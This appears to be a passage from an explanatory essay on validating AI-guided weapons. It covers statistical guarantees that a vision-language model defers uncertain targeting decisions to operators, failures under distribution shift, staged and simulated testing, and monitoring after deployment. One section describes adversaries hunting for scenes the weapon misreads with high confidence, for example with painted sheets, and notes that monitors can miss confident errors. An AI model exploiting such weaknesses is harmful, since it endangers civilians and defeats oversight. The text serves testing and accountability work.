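*Look Again Before You Abstain* applies guarantees of this kind to VLMs' claims about images. In the main experiment, LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, judged whether objects were present in 3,000 photographs. The researchers used one claim per photograph to keep the trials independent. With a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%, the system could accept only 14% of the claims. With a limit of 10%, it could accept 23%, which rose to 32% when the model could examine enlarged sections of the image in borderline cases.

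In another test, the model wrote its own descriptions, and about a fifth of the claims taken from them were hallucinated. With a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%, the system couldn't accept any of these claims. With a 10% limit, it could accept 24% of them, or 34% with the enlarged sections, slightly more than in the main experiment. Even a 5% error rate is 50 times the 1 in 1,000 discussed above, although the two rates have different denominators.

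*IntroConformal* (2026) takes its confidence signals from the VLM itself rather than from a second model. It kept the error rate below the guaranteed limit of 17% in every test, but stricter limits made the models abstain more. These methods can limit a VLM's errors, but mostly to rates too high to accept for attacks on people.

### When the battlefield differs from the test

Every guarantee so far assumes that the calibration scenes and the scenes in use come from the same source. In the school bus example, changing the mix of vehicles raised the sorting version's selective risk from 0.24% to 2.1%, well above the 0.75% that the original test would have supported.

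If the total variation distance between the two sources is $\delta$, the rate of missed deferrals can be as high as $\alpha + \delta$, where $\alpha$ is the guaranteed limit. With a limit of 0.1% and a $\delta$ of only 0.01, the rate could reach 1.1%, eleven times the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a related bound. In practice, nobody can measure $\delta$ for a battlefield that the weapon hasn't yet reached.

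Patel and Jung tested whether a threshold chosen in clear weather would still work in rain. It was meant to keep wrong detections below 10% of those accepted, on average per frame, but in rain the share was 17%. AUROC had not fallen (it was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain), so a test of discrimination alone would have missed the problem. Wrong detections had become more common and were spread differently over the frames. The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause. The result also assumes that frames are independent.

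*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that selective classifiers became "over-confidently wrong" as the data moved further from the training conditions. Its tests included cancer images from a different hospital system. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) presents a guarantee that covers several quantities at once, but does not claim that it holds under such shifts.

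One way to weaken the assumption is to give more weight to the calibration scenes that are more common in use. The weight of a scene $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is in use}}{\text{how common } x \text{ is in the calibration set}}$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee survives if the weights are correct and the same image would still have the same correct answer. The rule for choosing a threshold becomes

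$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,L_i + w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i$ is 1 for a missed deferral and 0 otherwise, and $x$ is the new scene.

Suppose that 1% of 5,000 calibration scenes were filmed at night, but 20% of the scenes in use are. Each night scene then has a weight of 20, and the weights total about 5,000. Even with no missed deferrals, the left side for a new night scene is 20/5,020, or 0.4%. That exceeds a limit of 0.1% at every threshold, so the weapon would defer every night scene. Avoiding this would take about 20,000 calibration scenes, compared with 999 when the sources match. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also concludes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and adds that errors in estimating the weights need separate control. Weighting can't help with kinds of scenes that are missing from the calibration set.

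Weighting also fails when the same evidence changes meaning, for example if soldiers begin to carry weapons on stretchers. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change for software that sorts written requests. Reweighting could not help, because the requests looked the same as before. When the change was small, recalibrating with new labels restored the required precision but roughly halved the share of requests the system could answer. When the change was twice as large, the recalibrated system abstained on every request.

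Patel and Jung suggest testing the old threshold in each new condition and recording whether the data show that it meets the limit, show that it doesn't, or are inconclusive. This keeps an inconclusive result from being mistaken for a pass. If the threshold meets the limit in every condition separately, it also meets it for any mix of them, provided that each condition looks the same in use as it did in the test. A commander with passing results for forest, desert and town could then use the weapon without knowing how often it would encounter each.

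### Supplying the scenes

Waiting for rare misreadings takes too long, so testers have to produce them.

Testers can withhold a whole category, such as stretchers, from the training and calibration images and then check whether the weapon defers when shown one. This imitates an object that the developers never thought of. Each category counts as one trial, however many images it contains. If the weapon deferred on all of 20 withheld categories, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for new categories would still be 14%, even if future unfamiliar categories resembled the withheld ones. Withholding a category is also hard with a VLM, because its original training on internet images probably included stretchers. After the test, the developers would want to add the stretchers to the training data, which would produce a different model from the one that passed.

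Staged scenes use real cameras, real terrain and actors, so testers know exactly what each image shows. They can film the same two people with a stretcher, a ladder and a rifle, from the same height and in the same light. But repeated images of one staging add little. If each of several stagings supplies $k$ images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a staging, $n$ images are worth about

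$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 30 stagings, 100 images of each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 images are worth about 59 trials, enough to show a rate below 5%.

The weapon will also read many of the staged scenes correctly. If it misreads one stretcher in 20, collecting 2,995 misreadings takes about 60,000 stretcher scenes. Testers could instead limit missed deferrals per stretcher scene. A weapon that misread one stretcher in 20 and deferred on 98% of those misreadings would miss a deferral in 1 of every 1,000 stretcher scenes, and 2,995 scenes without a missed deferral would be enough to show a lower rate. This measure is easier to test, but the result reflects good recognition as well as good self-assessment.

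Tests with staged scenes can measure how often a weapon's self-assessment is wrong in each kind of scene, but not how often each kind occurs in war. They also leave out situations that nobody thought to stage, and actors may not move like people who are wounded or afraid.

Simulation removes the limit on the number of test scenes. Software can generate a million stretcher scenes with known answers and change one detail at a time, as Pramono and colleagues did with their videos. A million independent trials without a failure would show a failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for scenes that the simulator can draw. A million images built from five stretcher models and one kind of smoke have much less variety than their number suggests. Simulation is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at proving that there are none. Testers can check the simulated results by staging some of the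 same scenes in front of a real camera and comparing the weapon's failure rates.

### Testers who try to make it fail

Random trials are a poor measure of how a weapon would perform against an opponent who searches for scenes that it misreads with high confidence. The most realistic test is to have an independent team search for such scenes with access to the weapon's confidence scores, since an enemy may capture a weapon and study it.

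If a team searching for dangerous scenes finds one, that proves such a scene exists, but not how often such scenes would arise naturally. If the team finds none, the weapon may be sound, or the team may have lacked time, money or imagination. The team also needs to be independent of the developers, who have probably corrected the failures they thought of.

Statistical guarantees can cover some attacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version in which testers replace each calibration scene's result with the worst result under a list of alterations, such as all pixel changes up to a certain size. If any of these alterations would make the weapon fail to defer when it should, the scene counts as a failure. The guarantee then holds for the listed alterations if testers can find the worst one for each scene. It doesn't cover unlisted alterations, which might include an enemy hanging up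 a painted sheet.

### Deciding without firing

The weapon's software can also run on unarmed surveillance drones, recording what it would have attacked and what it would have deferred to an operator, while people make the real decisions. This shows how often the weapon would defer in real terrain, and so how many operators it would need. It also supplies real scenes for testing.

Reviewers can look for missed deferrals first among the cases where the software and the people disagreed. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because both may have made the same mistake. In the example with 10,000 encounters, the weapon decided 9,000 cases itself and misread 40. A random sample of 500 of those 9,000 would include only about two of the misread cases. The reviewers may also get some cases wrong, particularly if they have only the original image. A second drone or a visit to the site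 would give a more reliable answer.

These trials don't test whether the weapon can break off an attack in time, and an enemy has little reason to design deceptions for an unarmed drone. The trials also require access to a place that resembles the battlefield. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that uncertainty about how AI weapons perform in combat could lead governments to seek out conflicts to test them in.

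### After a strike

Once the weapon is in use, its makers can monitor the images, the confidence scores and the deferral rate without knowing the right answers. A sudden rise in deferrals may show that the weapon has entered unfamiliar terrain. But the weapon can confidently misread scenes without any change in these measurements.

Detecting a weapon's errors requires knowing who or what it hit. The strike may have destroyed the evidence, and the enemy may hold the ground. When the weapon holds fire, the person in view walks away and may never be identified. Even when many people die, the number of deaths can remain in dispute. Opinio Juris cites an Airwars count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, and describes a gap between claims of precision and the harm that the Pentagon acknowledges.

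When past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, researchers call it the selective labels problem. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a way to estimate a model's error rate when outcomes are missing for this reason and the new environment also differs from the old one. In tests on intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true rate than those from methods that dealt with only one of the two problems. The method assumes that whether an outcome is known depends only on recorded features. Hospitals record a great deal about their patients, but whether anyone investigates a strike may depend on things that no sensor records, such as whether relatives of the dead can reach a journalist.

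Monitoring can be slow to detect a problem even when the right answers are known. In the experiment by Priye and colleagues, 2,000 checks detected a small change in what the evidence meant only 11.3% of the time. A weapon could make many wrongful attacks before its operators had enough evidence to withdraw it.

### After an update

A guarantee covers one fixed system, including the model, the prompt, the camera, the image processing and the threshold. Even a seemingly helpful change can break the guarantee. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, researchers let the model examine enlarged sections of an image but kept the old threshold, and errors exceeded the limit in all 300 repetitions of the test. Recalibrating the threshold with the enlargements included restored the guarantee. A drone given a better zoom would also need its threshold recalibrated.

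Changing the model can have a similar effect. Patel and Jung took a threshold from a detector trained on one dataset and used it with a detector trained on another. The threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, up from 8%, even though the second detector's confidence better separated correct detections from wrong ones. General-purpose models can also change a great deal between versions. Vals found such a change in the share of responses in which Claude marked targets.

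Testers can replay recorded scenes through each new version of the model, which is much cheaper than staging them again. Each version may misread different scenes, so testers have to count the misreadings for each one. They also have to withhold the recordings from the developers, who could otherwise train the model on them.

Repeated testing brings back the problem of trying too many thresholds. Suppose that developers submit ten versions, each with a true failure rate just above the limit, and that testers use new scenes each time. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is

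$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing a version at 5%, testers could allow each version only a 0.5% chance. With a failure limit of 1 in 1,000, each version would then need 5,296 trials without a failure instead of 2,995. A military that updated its model every month would soon have to choose between fewer updates, weaker evidence and a much larger testing programme.

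### What the rules require

The 2023 US directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* called for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and for new tests after changes to a system. It set limits on time and area, but it didn't set a maximum rate of missed deferrals or specify how to measure one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which binds many US allies, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but it doesn't prescribe a statistical test either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that militaries had no binding standards for validating AI systems, and that existing certification procedures, designed for conventional systems, offered little guidance on which measures to use.

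Car makers have more specific rules. As Patel and Jung explain, the standard ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to evaluate how a driving system responds to conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. A related specification, ISO/PAS 8800, requires them to identify and report cases where an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs. It also treats nearly identical frames in the training and test data as a lack of independence. But the statistical example in ISO 21448 assumes a single environment and doesn't cover others.

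In their Opinio Juris article on testing lagging behind adoption, Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey point out that AI companies set most of their own safety standards. The tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell to a government don't cover compliance with the law of war. Shoker and Dorsey also want tests to include the operators, the displays, the chain of command and the pace of work, rather than the model alone, because a model that does well on a fixed benchmark may behave differently when operators have seconds to check each of thousands of outputs. Testing deferral this way would mean measuring whether the human prevents the attack as well as whether the weapon refers the decision to them.

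Shoker and Dorsey say the United States is also losing its capacity to run such tests. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Pentagon credits the centre with an AI assistant that cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this claim, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that saving time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. They want governments to prove before deployment that a system can work within the law, instead of leaving others to find evidence of harm afterwards.
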